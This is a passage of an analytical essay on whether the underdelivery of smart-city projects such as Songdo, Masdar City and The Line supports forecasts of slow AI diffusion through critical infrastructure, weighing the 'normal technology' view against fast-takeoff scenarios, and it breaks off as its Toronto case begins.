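# What Stalled Smart-City Projects Imply for Forecasts of Rapid AI Diffusion

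## What smart cities promised and what AI forecasts claim

A smart city relies on networked sensors and software to run its services. Traffic lights respond to waiting cars, bins send a signal when they are full, and control-room staff can monitor it all on a screen. Companies and governments began promoting the idea in earnest around 2005. By the start of the 2020s the enthusiasm had faded, as Vanian reported in *Why smart-city tech has lost its buzz* (2021), and most of the large projects had delivered far less than their sponsors had announced.

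If smart-city software that already worked could not spread on schedule, should planners discount forecasts that AI will run power grids, waterworks and traffic within a few years? That depends on what delayed smart-city projects and on what forecasters mean when they say that AI will spread.

### What the sponsors set out to connect

An integrated smart-city project links several urban systems, such as traffic, energy and lighting, through shared sensors, data and software. A single-purpose device is one that a city or utility buys and runs on its own, such as a smart meter (an electricity meter that sends in its own readings) or an adaptive traffic signal. Barcelona's bins that signal when they need emptying and Santander's thousands of parking sensors, both described in *We Were Promised Smart Cities. What Happened?* (Glover, 2022), are close to single-purpose devices. A city can buy such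 bins without involving the electricity company, but an integrated project needs the cooperation of whoever runs each system, because its promised value comes from linking them.

Songdo, a new city on South Korea's Yellow Sea coast, shows most clearly what the links were for. Cisco, the American network-equipment maker, announced a $47 million investment in a company that would manage Songdo's buildings, guard its premises, connect its homes and offer residents a virtual concierge, all over the same network. Eco-Business' *Cisco bets on South Korean smart city* describes a penthouse on the 63rd floor where a visitor could set the lights, music, temperature and blinds from one screen on the wall. "Everything will be connected - buildings, cars, energy - everything," a Cisco executive said, as quoted in *Cisco Helps Build "Instant Cities"* (Halbur, 2010).

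*Songdo blazes smart city trail*, an insider's account by Herzberg, traces Cisco's smart-city idea to a small team working in Saudi Arabia and Dubai in 2005 and 2006. In September 2006 Cisco launched Connected Urban Development, with San Francisco and Amsterdam among the three founding cities, and promised better energy efficiency, lower carbon emissions from transport and a different way of managing cities. IBM followed with its Smarter Planet campaign, which its chief executive, Sam Palmisano, helped to launch with a speech in New York on 6 November 2008, according to *25 Things You Might Not Know About IBMs Smarter Planet Strategy* (Taft, 2009). In its sales slides, IBM (2009) told customers that they could now "measure, sense and see the exact condition of everything", including cities. IBM's *Berlin 2009* reports that more than 340 leaders from 130 cities came to the company's first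 forum on smart cities. Governments were both buyers and sponsors. The Emirati government helped to pay for Masdar City, a planned zero-carbon city outside Abu Dhabi, and China intended to build hundreds of new cities.

The promises of smart cities changed over time. UMass Amherst's *Are "smart" cities living up to the hype?*, which summarizes research by Burcu Baykurt and Christoph Raetzsch, describes how American technology companies first sold efficiency and energy saving, then, after the financial crisis of 2008–09, offered growth and innovation to cities that were short of cash. This change makes the record harder to judge than it looks, because a city that bought sensors to save energy and later justified them as a way to attract start-ups has no single goal to measure the results against.

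Some early claims of success also had little to do with integration. In January 2010 Palmisano cited reduced congestion in some cities, more efficient health care and lower power use in homes with smart meters (Burt, 2010, *IBM CEO Palmisano Touts Smarter Planet Strategy*). Each is a gain within one service, and the smart meter is a single-purpose device.

### Adoption, diffusion and the machinery underneath

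Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of that use through an economy or society. Both definitions come from *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that predicts decades of slow diffusion for AI. A water company that signs a contract for leak-detection software has adopted it, but there has been little diffusion if most other water companies never do the same.

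Critical systems, such as power, water, hospitals and air traffic control, are those whose failure endangers lives or essential services. Much of their machinery runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. *Operational technology*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, lists industrial control, building management and fire control systems as examples. The computer that opens a valve at a water treatment works is operational technology, while the one that prints the water bill is ordinary office computing, where a mistake can be fixed with a phone call.

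### Five frictions

Friction here means anything that delays a technology's use, other than limits in what the technology can do. Five kinds of friction recur in explanations of the smart city's troubles.

Procurement is the set of rules and steps a public body follows to choose and buy goods and services. A household can buy a better router within days, but a city that wants better traffic software may have to write a specification, invite bids, score them and give the losing bidders time to object. By then, the winning product may be out of date.

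New technology must also connect to a city's legacy systems, the older equipment and software still in service, such as signal cabinets, pumping stations and billing databases. Cities cannot switch these systems off for a month to find out what they do.

Privacy opposition comes from residents, campaigners or courts who object to what a system records. A lamp-post camera that counts cars also films whoever walks past. Sidewalk Labs, Google's sister company, dropped its planned Toronto neighbourhood in 2020 amid a political fight with privacy advocates on one side.

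Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange data and work together. If a city's parking sensors and traffic lights come from different suppliers and use different data formats, somebody has to write software to translate between them and repair it whenever either supplier changes its product. Buying everything from one company avoids this work but makes the city dependent on that company.

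Weak governance means that no one has the authority, money and skill to decide and follow through. The police may want to hang a camera on a lamp post that the lighting department owns and the utility powers, and none of the three can decide alone who pays for repairs. *The Rise of the Smart Compound* (2026), a paper on privately run smart districts, cites research that ranks such fragmented authority among the most persistent barriers to smart-city programmes in developing countries. *World Smart Cities Outlook 2024*, a United Nations report by Gerli, Mora and colleagues (2024), also lists inadequate governance frameworks among the obstacles, particularly in the Global South.

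Of the five obstacles, legacy systems and missing interoperability are partly engineering problems. Enough cheap engineering labour from AI might reduce them, but programming cannot shorten a statutory objection period.

### What a forecast of rapid diffusion claims

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when an AI capability first exists, when widely used products or workflows contain it, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Forecasts of rapid diffusion predict short gaps between these stages. Their defenders expect highly capable systems to adapt to the organisations that use them, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. They also expect firms and states that delay adoption to lose ground to competitors. *AI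 as Normal Technology* rejects this view. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, presents something close to its most extreme form, in which special economic zones waive red tape and produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

Experts' AI timelines depend heavily on what they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues report a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. These forecasts are now dated, and rewording a question can shift such answers by ten or fifteen years, but that would not account for a 69-year gap.

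"AI will spread through infrastructure" can mean at least three things, and they face very different amounts of friction.

Use by office workers is the easiest form of AI adoption. An engineer at a power company can draft a report with a chatbot, perhaps on a personal subscription that the company has not approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study in critical infrastructure, found staff doing this without waiting for official approval. One participant blamed the slow approval on five-year planning cycles, and another blamed it on four-year regulatory cycles.

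Using AI inside infrastructure organisations is a larger step because the organisation itself builds it into planning, maintenance or monitoring. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies in seven countries, describes typical cases. A model uses past equipment data to predict which machine will need repair, or detects early signs of a fault and alerts an operator. A person still decides what to do. The organisation first has to buy the system, connect it to old equipment and find someone to take responsibility for it.

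An AI directly controls physical equipment when its output moves a valve or trips a breaker without a person approving each action. CISA advises operators to limit this, and judges that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But CISA also notes in the same guidance that some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads, so direct control by narrow AI exists. In the bolder forecasts, general systems will also control whole networks within a few years.

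A survey figure such as "most utilities use AI" could be true even if only office workers use it, so it is not evidence that control rooms do. The smart-city comparison is most relevant to AI that must be built into equipment the public depends on. It hardly applies to office chatbots, which can be adopted without digging up streets or issuing tenders.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case for discounting the forecasts runs:

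1. Integrated smart-city projects delivered much less than their sponsors promised.
2. The main causes were not technical.
3. Those causes still exist in the organisations that run cities and critical systems.
4. AI can neither remove those causes nor avoid them.
5. So AI will spread slowly through physical infrastructure and critical systems.

Plenty of general testimony supports Premise 1, underdelivery. UMass Amherst quotes Baykurt as saying that the efforts of cities such as Las Vegas, San Diego, Columbus and Kansas City led to "little or no measurable outcomes". Singapore Management University calls the success of smart-city initiatives "piecemeal at best" and adds that many never get past the pilot stage. This is a failure of replication, which means repeating elsewhere what worked in a pilot. Such verdicts tend to focus on famous disappointments. Case reports would be better evidence,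 and audits that compare results with written targets would be better still.

Premise 2, the claim about causes, is less certain than it sounds. Gökçe Günel, an anthropologist who wrote a book on Masdar City, told Glover that smart cities' troubles lie more with the institutions that run them than with the technology. But Glover attributes Masdar's delays largely to the 2008 financial crisis, mentions that Songdo could not fill its buildings, and includes technical hurdles among the reasons Columbus fell short. A credit crunch and a shortage of tenants are non-technical causes, but neither is one of the five frictions. If shortages of money and demand caused most of the trouble, premise 2 still holds, but the lesson for AI changes, because AI may have enough of both. Field trials help separate these explanations by showing whether the equipment worked once installed, and so do comparisons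 between cities that bought the same technology under different rules.

The evidence for premise 3, that the causes persist, comes from adoption surveys and from the people who run critical systems. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and security in critical infrastructure, describes plants that operate continuously, leave few windows for testing, mix old equipment with new and depend on vendors who disclose little about their products. CISA reports similar problems with older machines that lack standard data formats. This is good evidence that the obstacles remain, but it does not measure how many years of delay they cause.

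Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. It could fail if AI removed some of the frictions. An AI that writes tender documents, data-format converters and safety paperwork would reduce several at once. It could also fail if developers avoided the frictions. *The Rise of the Smart Compound* points out that a private developer who owns all the land can specify a single system from the start and has no old equipment to retrofit. Context's opinion piece *Smart cities failed. Sentient cities are coming next* makes a similar case for Riyadh, where the government is building new infrastructure around AI. But Songdo and Masdar were also built from scratch, so smart-city developers have already tried this remedy. Finally, AI could leave every friction in place but be worth so much more than a networked street lamp that organisations adopt it anyway. Robotaxis, data centres and the AI now used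 in power, water, hospitals and air traffic control show which of these has begun to happen.

Past forecasts bear on the conclusion more directly because they can supply a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to serve as a guide to it. Whether smart cities and AI belong in the same reference class is open to dispute. The sales language is similar, with the consultancy BCG's current pitch, *The AI-First City*, offering cities a "digital nervous system". The technology differs more. Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues (2023) observe in *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* that smart-city systems mostly counted things and informed officials, who then decided, whereas urban AI increasingly makes decisions and acts on them. A dashboard saves nothing if nobody consults it. A system that retimes the traffic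 lights itself doesn't need to be consulted, so AI could deliver benefits that the smart city never did, but it would also need permission to act, which dashboards did not.

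## Theories of why diffusion is slow or fast

Whether AI can remove or avoid the frictions that held back smart cities depends on why diffusion takes time. Two camps disagree about how much of the delay comes from institutions and how much from work that AI could do itself.

### Speed limits outside the technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy eventually. They separate stages that people tend to merge when they talk about "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion come afterwards, and may require new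 laws, new habits and reorganised companies. A breakthrough in invention is therefore poor evidence about when a water company will change how it runs its pumps.

Safety limits how fast a system can learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop: better software allowed harder driving, which produced better data for improving the software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Laboratory testing is an imperfect substitute for real use. A sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic, for example, performed far worse in hospitals than in the company's own validation. The safety limit is even stricter for a power grid, because its operator can't let a model learn by causing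 blackouts.

Organisations are slow for a different reason, which is that much of what they know is in their employees' heads and nobody has written it down in a form that a model could be trained on. Each sector, and sometimes each organisation, has to work out for itself how to use AI, and privacy rules may stop them from pooling what they learn. For example, a waterworks in Leeds gains little from what one in Lyon has already learned about using AI.

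### Motors on old shafts

The main precedent for the view that diffusion is slow is the electrification of American factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but electricity made little visible difference to productivity for nearly forty years.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories switched from steam to electric power in stages. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts all turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. When owners first bought electric motors, they put them where the steam engine had been and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single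 motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft ("group drive"), and eventually each machine its own motor ("unit drive").

Most of the gain came with unit drive. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. But a factory owner with a sound multi-storey building full of shafts had little reason to pull it down. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. According to Devine, some older plants kept using a motor to turn their line shafts until the 1960s.

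This explanation based on legacy systems fits cities well, but summaries of the slow view tend to leave out other parts of it. David and Wright also stress that electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build large regional networks. Industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and investment in new plant was strong. Once these conditions coincided, electricity's share of factory power rose quickly, from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity had grown by less than one percent a year for about three decades. It then grew by more than five percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

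The precedent of electrification supports a long wait followed by rapid adoption, with the length of the wait depending on the price of power, the rules on utilities and the age of the buildings. AI reaches most workplaces over existing networks, which removes one of electricity's delays, but not the delay caused by old equipment that still works. People also had to discover new factory layouts by trial and error, because electric motors could not design them. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether AI adoption would also depend on people working out such changes.

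### What the slow view now claims

Many readers became more sympathetic to the view that AI will diffuse slowly after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. It allows for capabilities to keep rising fast, but holds that many limits on what AI can achieve lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, one of their examples of a failure to modernise, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs.

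The guide also argues that gains are modest because earlier software has already sped up much of what software can speed up, so AI often improves steps that were not causing the delay. Deployment also differs from diffusion, since a company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight and find that hardly any of them use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and they decline to describe what 2035 or 2045 will look like. Without an estimate of how long institutions will take to adapt, the theory that AI's impacts must wait for them is compatible with almost any date. In a footnote to the guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they do concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI automates the research that makes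 AI better.

By November 2026, the emphasis had shifted to how institutions could change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, as well as people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside. When someone predicts that AI will cure most diseases, a sceptic can reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and ask how to make trials faster. The equivalent question for a power grid is whether a regulator could shorten a safety review without weakening it. If so, the delay is partly a choice, and a forecast of slow diffusion depends partly on governments continuing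 to choose it.

### Weak links

Economists have put a similar idea into equations, sometimes calling it the O-ring theory after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) states that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a process limits the speed of the whole, and that organisational and political change can be that part.

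Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the economy from this idea. Output depends on many tasks, and a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves the total finite. Suppose that AI performs some tasks with infinite productivity and that those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. Total output then rises by a factor of

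(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The table applies the formula to three shares. The software row uses software's share of American output, and the cognitive row uses one third, an assumed share for work that people could do remotely on a computer.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
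| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, so infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work enlarges the economy by less than a fifth. The table also shows that at σ = 0.75 the same AI more than triples output. Someone who thinks tasks substitute for one another easily can therefore accept the rest of the model and still expect a boom.

They then simulate growth over time, with automation producing new ideas that speed up further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even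 this is too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints on growth.

These simulations are less reliable than the precision of their results suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks American industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

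Jones and Tonetti's result about the past is sturdier. If American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only kept improving the machines it already used, it would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth on their main estimate, and 57 percent on a more cautious one. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding new places to use them. This supports the slow view's concern with diffusion, though the model covers whole industries and does not include permits or tenders. Jones and Tonetti also list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that seem likely to need people for decades, which is close to what a city does when it modernises a pumping station.

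### The case for speed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that fitting it into existing work is close to trivial. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. Doctors began asking ChatGPT about treatment plans without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything.

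Applied to infrastructure, the argument is that AI can do the integration work itself. Most old control equipment comes with manuals, screens and data formats designed for people. An AI that can read the manual, operate the screen and write the data converter doesn't need the supplier to cooperate or the city to replace the equipment. Smart-city software couldn't do this. If engineers' labour was the main cost of interoperability, smart-city projects are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

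AI Futures Project also contends that the boldest adopters set the pace, so it hardly matters how long the most cautious hospital waits. This is convincing where customers can switch or rivals can enter, but much weaker for water networks, because households can't switch to a water company that adopts AI sooner. Competition would have to work between countries or whole industries, where it is slower. The adopters who matter most in the group's account, however, are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The group concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially those involving robots and refitted factories, and expects AI to help overcome them with "intellectual and bureaucratic assistance".

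AI assistance could speed up tenders and safety files, and the regulator could use AI to read them. But objectors can use it too. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in competitive fields such as legal services, productivity gains from AI feed an arms race. A losing bidder who can produce a 200-page challenge at almost no cost will produce more of them. AI Futures Project suggests that laboratories with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That is possible, but it assumes that superintelligence will arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the concept is incoherent as people usually describe it.

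The AI Futures reply is stronger on learning from real use. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving took may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data. Future systems might need far less experience. But proving that a system does a job safely is a separate problem from learning to do it. An operator needs about three million hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a controller fails less than once in a million hours, however quickly the controller learned. A thousand identical controllers could accumulate those hours in about four months, but somebody would first have to allow them all to run.

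Other writers expect developers to leave the old equipment alone and build new. In *AI 2027*, this happens in special economic zones. *The Industrial Explosion*, a forum essay, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next come robot factories that can copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology, and then manufacturing at very small physical scales. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to reach a similar rate, with a fully automated economy doubling its output roughly every year. At that pace, output would grow about a thousandfold in roughly a decade, and the new stock would outgrow the old so quickly that retrofitting would hardly matter.

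The history of electrification partly supports this, since unit drive (a separate electric motor for each machine) paid off in new factories. But companies can build a robot factory wherever a government welcomes it, while sewers and traffic junctions have to stay where the city is. New-build AI could therefore transform manufacturing, and perhaps power generation, while the water mains under an old city change at the old pace. The annual doubling also assumes full automation, at which point Jones and Tonetti's weak links disappear as well.

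Competition might lead governments to loosen their rules. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, even if they lose the race to build the most capable AI. A democracy that saw a rival's industry doubling every year would have a strong reason to shorten its own reviews. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race to cut corners on safety, but they argue that regulation ends such races by making firms bear the costs. They point to self-driving cars, where the company with the strongest reputation for caution did best. However, their analysis excludes military AI, and the pressure to relax rules would probably be greatest where states are rivals.

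Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a position between these views. Kapoor and colleagues cite his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for its prediction of a century's progress compressed into a few years, and classify it as technological determinism. That is a little unfair, because Amodei lists legal requirements and people's reluctance to change their habits among the constraints on very powerful AI, and expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. This version of the fast view is easier to defend than one in which the obstacles disappear, and it also implies some delay.

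Some critics of the view that AI will spread slowly accept most of what it says about diffusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It disputes the comparison with electricity, on the grounds that earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, while AI does some of the thinking. On this argument, slow institutions are evidence about institutions and not about AI. That is fair, but anyone forecasting how soon AI will run a city's pumps needs evidence about institutions.

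### Three illustrations

The numbers in these examples are invented. They show how delay behaves under simple assumptions and do not estimate any real project.

Suppose that an integrated smart-city project needs the consent of ten bodies, and that each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is about 35 percent, whereas a single-purpose device that needs only one consent, such as a smart bin, has a 90 percent chance. Officials could therefore seem to obstruct smart cities even if they were just as willing to approve them as smart bins. If AI improved proposals enough to raise each body's chance of agreeing to 99 percent, the project's chance would rise to about 90 percent. Reducing the number of bodies to three would raise it to 73 percent, even if each still had a 90 percent chance of agreeing. The independence assumption probably makes these estimates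 for projects too low, because a determined mayor can persuade several departments at once.

Suppose instead that all ten eventually agree and work in parallel. Each approval takes six months on average, with exponentially distributed waits, so a pending approval has the same chance of arriving next month however long it has already taken. Most arrive fairly soon and a few take very long. The last one arrives after an average of 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 17.6 months, nearly three times the average for a single approval. If AI made five of the ten instantaneous, the wait for the other five would still average 13.7 months. A rule that treated silence after twelve months as consent would cap the whole wait at twelve months without any AI. That rule might be a bad idea for some projects, such as a nuclear plant, but it illustrates why Kapoor and colleagues want to study institutions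 as well as models.

If technical work takes 30 percent of a rollout's time and AI makes it ten times faster, while the other work takes as long as before, the total time falls by only 27 percent. A ten-year programme would still take about seven years and four months. Even infinitely fast engineering would save no more than 30 percent. If AI makes technical work ten times faster and also halves the time for half of the remaining work, such as drafting and checking documents, the total falls by about 45 percent, and the ten years become about five and a half. The case for fast diffusion therefore depends on AI speeding up the non-technical work, where a gain much smaller than tenfold would make a large difference.

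### Where the predictions differ

Both theories predict that AI will spread among office workers before it reaches control rooms, and that new sites will adopt it faster than old ones, so neither pattern would help show which theory is right. Ordinary economic growth over the next decade would not settle much either. When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of the past, the future looks the same for about 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task.

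Retrofits are a better test. If AI does its own integration work, the time from contract to operation in an old plant should fall with each generation of models. If the slow view is right, engineering time will fall but total time will fall much less, so waiting will take up a growing share of every project. In the last illustration, the non-technical share of project time rises from 70 to 96 percent when engineering becomes ten times faster.

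The slow view also predicts that the gap between integrated projects and single-purpose devices will persist, because an integrated project still needs every owner's consent. The fast view predicts that linking systems will become cheap enough for integrated projects to start catching up, at least where technical incompatibility was the obstacle. After a serious accident, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect regulators to tighten the rules and careful firms to gain, while a theory built on competition between states predicts that governments will avoid tightening the rules for fear of falling behind other states.

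The slow view also predicts that a utility could face AI-assisted attacks years before it has approved much AI of its own. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a related point that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because damaging one link can be enough. On the fast view, the utility's defences should improve at nearly the same speed as the attacks, since the AI that finds the flaws could also install the repairs.

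## Case reports: Songdo, Masdar, Toronto and San Diego

Both theories predict that new sites will adopt technology faster than old ones. Songdo was built on a reclaimed tidal flat and Masdar City on desert, so their developers had no old signal cabinets to connect to and few residents who could object. Yet both cities fell well behind their plans, which makes legacy systems and privacy campaigners poor explanations for what went wrong. Toronto and San Diego, where people already lived, had different problems.

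### Songdo

How far Songdo fell short depends on which plan one uses. Jung's *Songdo City* (2024), a study for a non-profit that promotes new cities, gives a target of 500,000 residents by 2020. NewCities' *South Korea Conceptualizes the Ultimate Smart City* lists an intended population of 252,000, with another 300,000 to 400,000 people commuting in, and Asia Business Daily's *Development of Songdo District 11... 'Songdo Jaipungyeongchae Granoble' Scheduled for Supply* gives 300,000. By 2024 about 210,000 people lived there, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Population Influx' Increases Administrative Demand in Songdo International City*. That is 42 percent of the highest target and 83 percent of the lowest. The 500,000 figure may include commuters, in which case Songdo's reputation as a ghost city comes partly from comparing its residents alone with a target for residents and commuters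 combined.

Songdo's delay is easier to establish. NewCities gives 2020 as the completion date and $40 billion as the cost. JLL, a property firm, reported that Songdo was only 56 percent complete after sixteen years and about $35 billion. Incheon Metropolitan City's *Songdo Waterfront Phases 1 and 2 to be Completed Next Year* (2026) reports that the city government was still building a waterway through the district in January 2026.

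Songdo did get its technology. According to Jung, Cisco built the whole digital network and ran the services on it. A surveillance system detects unusual movements and sounds and alerts the police. Residents open rubbish chutes with an identity card, sensors reject badly sorted rubbish, and air pressure carries the rest through pipes to a central plant. People still dump rubbish illegally, which Jung attributes to bins being too few or too much trouble to use.

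Songdo was built from scratch but still faced interoperability problems. *Autonomous urban systems in Songdo, Republic of Korea* (Al Masri, 2026), a case study for a United Nations-backed initiative, lists linking the traffic, energy, water, waste and safety systems among the biggest challenges. The city responded with a central data platform and open standards such as BACnet, a communication protocol for building controls. New machines from different makers can be as incompatible as old ones, although a developer who buys everything at once can insist on a shared standard.

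It is less clear how much the linked systems achieved. Al Masri reports that Songdo uses 30 to 40 percent less energy per person than cities of similar size, and that drones and better-routed ambulances cut emergency response times by about as much. But Al Masri describes these figures as "achieved or intended", cites no source for them, and elsewhere lists the emergency drones and autonomous ambulances as plans for 2025 to 2027. Jung cites 2015 research that found the average Songdo resident used more electricity and water than the average South Korean. That finding is old and uses a different comparison, so it doesn't strictly contradict Al Masri. It is still better evidence, because Al Masri doesn't separate results from goals.

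Songdo mainly lacked companies. The flats in the first apartment block sold out within five days, raising $1 billion, but foreign firms were much less keen. In a 2007 survey of companies considering a move, half named high costs and inadequate incentives as the greatest obstacles. Jung reports that land cost four times as much as in nearby Shanghai, and labour seven times as much. The tax breaks excluded South Korean firms, and other free economic zones in the country were soon competing for the same industries. The 2008 recession then slowed investment further, and the developer allegedly turned to housing, which was a safer way to make money. The government had built the city to attract foreigners, but by 2020 only 3 percent of residents were foreign-born.

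Companies in that survey were complaining about costs a year before the recession began. Many accounts blame the recession for Songdo's troubles, but it probably worsened a weakness already in the plan.

Authority over Songdo was also divided. The appointed Incheon Free Economic Zone Authority ran it from day to day, but the central government set tax rates and limited growth near Seoul. Later governments preferred to develop other regions. The central government also ordered the buy-back of non-performing land, over the developer's strong objections. Songdo therefore had weak governance even though it was built on empty land, but this seems to have held back offices and investment more than sensors.

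### Masdar City and The Line

Abu Dhabi announced Masdar City in 2006 as a $22 billion city for about 50,000 residents, to be finished around 2016. By 2016 only a few hundred people lived there, most of them students at its research institute, and the developer had postponed completion to 2030. The population has since grown into the thousands. Masdar did build a solar plant and shaded streets that stay cooler than the surrounding desert.

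Masdar's transport technology worked, but it stalled for a reason outside the five frictions. The original plan kept cars out and put small driverless pods under the streets. The pods carried people successfully on a short pilot line with two passenger stations, but Masdar never built the full network. It was expensive, and improving electric cars offered a cheaper substitute before the pods had spread.

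Glover blames the financial crisis for much of Masdar's delay. The timing fits that explanation better in Masdar than in Songdo, because the crisis struck before Masdar had any residents to keep construction going. *The Rise of the Smart Compound* cites Masdar as a place to test robots and renewable energy, which is a useful role but a much smaller one than housing 50,000 people.

The Line, in Saudi Arabia, is the most extreme plan of this kind. It was planned as a straight city 170 kilometres long, for up to 9 million people, within Neom, a development with an announced cost of $500 billion. The government at first expected 1.5 million residents by 2030. According to press reports in 2024, it had come to expect fewer than 300,000, with only about 2.4 kilometres of the city finished by 2030. Berrone, in *Why Futuristic, Tech-Centered 'Smart City' Projects Are Destined To Fail*, wrote in February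 2026 that Saudi Arabia had recently scaled the project back. The Line has no permanent residents, so no one can yet judge from it how well its technology would work.

Berrone blames governance, including a lack of legitimacy and accountability. He may be right, but he treats The Line as having failed for the same reasons as Dunia Cyber City in Zanzibar, which is still only a proposal. He also points out that none of the top five cities for technology in his index of nearly 200 is in the top five overall. But the technology score counts things like mobile coverage and phones per head, so it is weak evidence about linked city systems. A simpler explanation for The Line is that a government announced a city for millions before establishing that millions would move there or who would pay for it.

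Demand and finance therefore account for more of the shortfall in these new cities than the five frictions do. A new city has to persuade people and companies to move there before its sensors are of use to anyone, whereas a water company that buys leak-detection software already has customers. So Songdo's empty offices are poor evidence that AI will spread slowly through existing waterworks.

But Songdo is better evidence against *AI 2027*'s reliance on special economic zones, because it was part of South Korea's first free economic zone. The zone relaxed labour rules, cut taxes and gave the developer empty land, but it did not create demand from foreign companies or stop later governments from changing their minds. A robot factory needs buyers more than residents, so it might do better in such a zone than Songdo did, though it would still depend on finance and a government that kept its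 promises.

### How Sidewalk Toronto grew

Toronto's waterfront was also largely vacant, but it lay beside the centre of a large city with opinionated residents. In 2001 the city, the province of Ontario and the federal government set up a public corporation, Waterfront Toronto, and gave it 25 years to redevelop the area. Botero Arcila's 2025 legal study, *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, gives the most detailed account of what followed.

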